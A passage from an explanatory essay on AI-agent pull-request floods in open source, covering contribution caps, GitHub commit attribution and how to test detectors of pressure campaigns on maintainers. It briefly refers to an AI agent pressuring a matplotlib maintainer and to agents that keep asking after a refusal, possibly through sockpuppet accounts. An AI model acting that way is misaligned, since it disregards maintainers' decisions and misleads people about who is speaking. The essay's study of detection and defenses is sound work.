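There is little evidence about the effects of the limits. GitHub's article quotes three maintainers who welcome them but gives no measurements, and one maintainer mostly describes what the project expects to happen. Another works on OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent in the matplotlib dispute. The OpenClaw project had received so many pull requests that it built its own bots to fight spam.

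*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data. Its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account opened 12 in under three hours. The project capped outsiders at three open pull requests each, asked for meaningful human oversight of agents, and began closing pull requests much faster when their authors left review comments unanswered.

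The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December, but that doesn't prove the cap failed. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month had more than tripled between June and October, and a cap of three per account still allows 200 accounts to have 600 open pull requests. The project also made several other changes at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The clearest improvement came from running automated tests on contributors' own allowances instead of the project's. Tests that on some days had waited more than seven hours to start now ran within minutes.

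Nobody seems to have measured how the controls affect newcomers. Afroz and colleagues found an 18% shortfall in one-time contributors' merge rate, but their finding dates from 2025, before any of these controls existed. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar projects that didn't. One obstacle they point out is that GitHub's data shows a project's current settings but not when those settings changed.

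Newcomers may also lose out even if a project changes no settings. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb recalls once giving new contributors priority because teaching them was an investment in the community. Lamb now plans to concentrate on people who use the software, so a beginner who wants to learn by contributing would get less help.

### Who can see what

A maintainer can judge from the thread whether a reply dealt with the objection about ambiguous dates, but usually can't tell whether two of the accounts in it belong to one person.

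GitHub has better evidence about accounts. *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that the author's name on a commit is only text, which anyone with write access can set to anything. GitHub now also records and shows which signed-in account uploaded each commit. This makes it harder to pass off a commit as a colleague's, but the record identifies only the account, not the person or agent using it. GitHub also can't use its sign-in records to determine whether 03/04 is ambiguous.

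An operator can read the agent's instructions, its plans and any drafts it didn't post. The model's developer may also be able to see some of this if the agent runs on the developer's servers and the privacy terms allow it. The developer sees none of this if the operator runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

Each party should therefore handle the part of the problem it can see. Operators can prevent the most trouble with the least effort by telling an agent to stop after a refusal unless it has a new reason that addresses the objection. A maintainer who suspects sockpuppets can report the accounts to GitHub instead of accusing anyone in the thread. GitHub could confirm that the accounts are linked without publishing who owns them.

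### Building a fair test

To test a detector, researchers should use a broad sample of threads in which a maintainer refused something and somebody asked again. A sample drawn from complaints would miss the threads in which the maintainer gave in without complaining. Each test case should be a whole thread plus any related ones, since the pressure on Collin was spread over two threads. The detector should receive only the messages up to a given date, as it would in a live dispute.

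Both the maintainer and the contributor should label each thread. Raskin and colleagues' labels came from maintainers and their bots, so those labels can't be used to measure how often the accused contributors had a good answer. Researchers could ask both sides the same factual questions, such as whether the refusal gave a reason and whether later messages addressed that reason, then ask readers with no stake in the dispute. If the two sides still disagree, the researchers should report the detector's results on those threads separately instead of deciding who is right.

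The harmless threads need to include legitimate campaigns, such as an open petition, a security researcher with a deadline, and a blind user who asks again at each release. These threads should be about as long as the pressure campaigns and contain about as many messages. Otherwise a program that only counts messages could score well. Researchers can also run such a program to check that the detector does better.

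Anyone testing a detector should keep some projects entirely out of training. Two projects supplied much of Raskin and colleagues' sample, so a detector trained on a random half could do well on the rest just by learning those projects' habits. It could still fail elsewhere, as happened with the classifier based on review logs, which worked at Google but did little better than chance on GitHub.

The harmless group also has to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms on 600 harmless threads, researchers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. In the invented example, 95% precision required a rate of roughly 0.05%, and showing that a detector's rate is below that would take about 6,000 harmless threads with no false alarms. Researchers should report the rate separately for newcomers and for people writing in a second language, since a low overall rate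 can hide a high one for either group.

Threads can disappear before anyone studies them. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests, but seven were gone by the time they read them, and others may have disappeared earlier. A public collection would need to save threads early and protect people accused of manipulation, since they may be innocent.

No public dataset appears to meet these conditions. The closest ones label toxicity, pushback or AI slop, so a detector could score well on any of them without being able to detect civil pressure.
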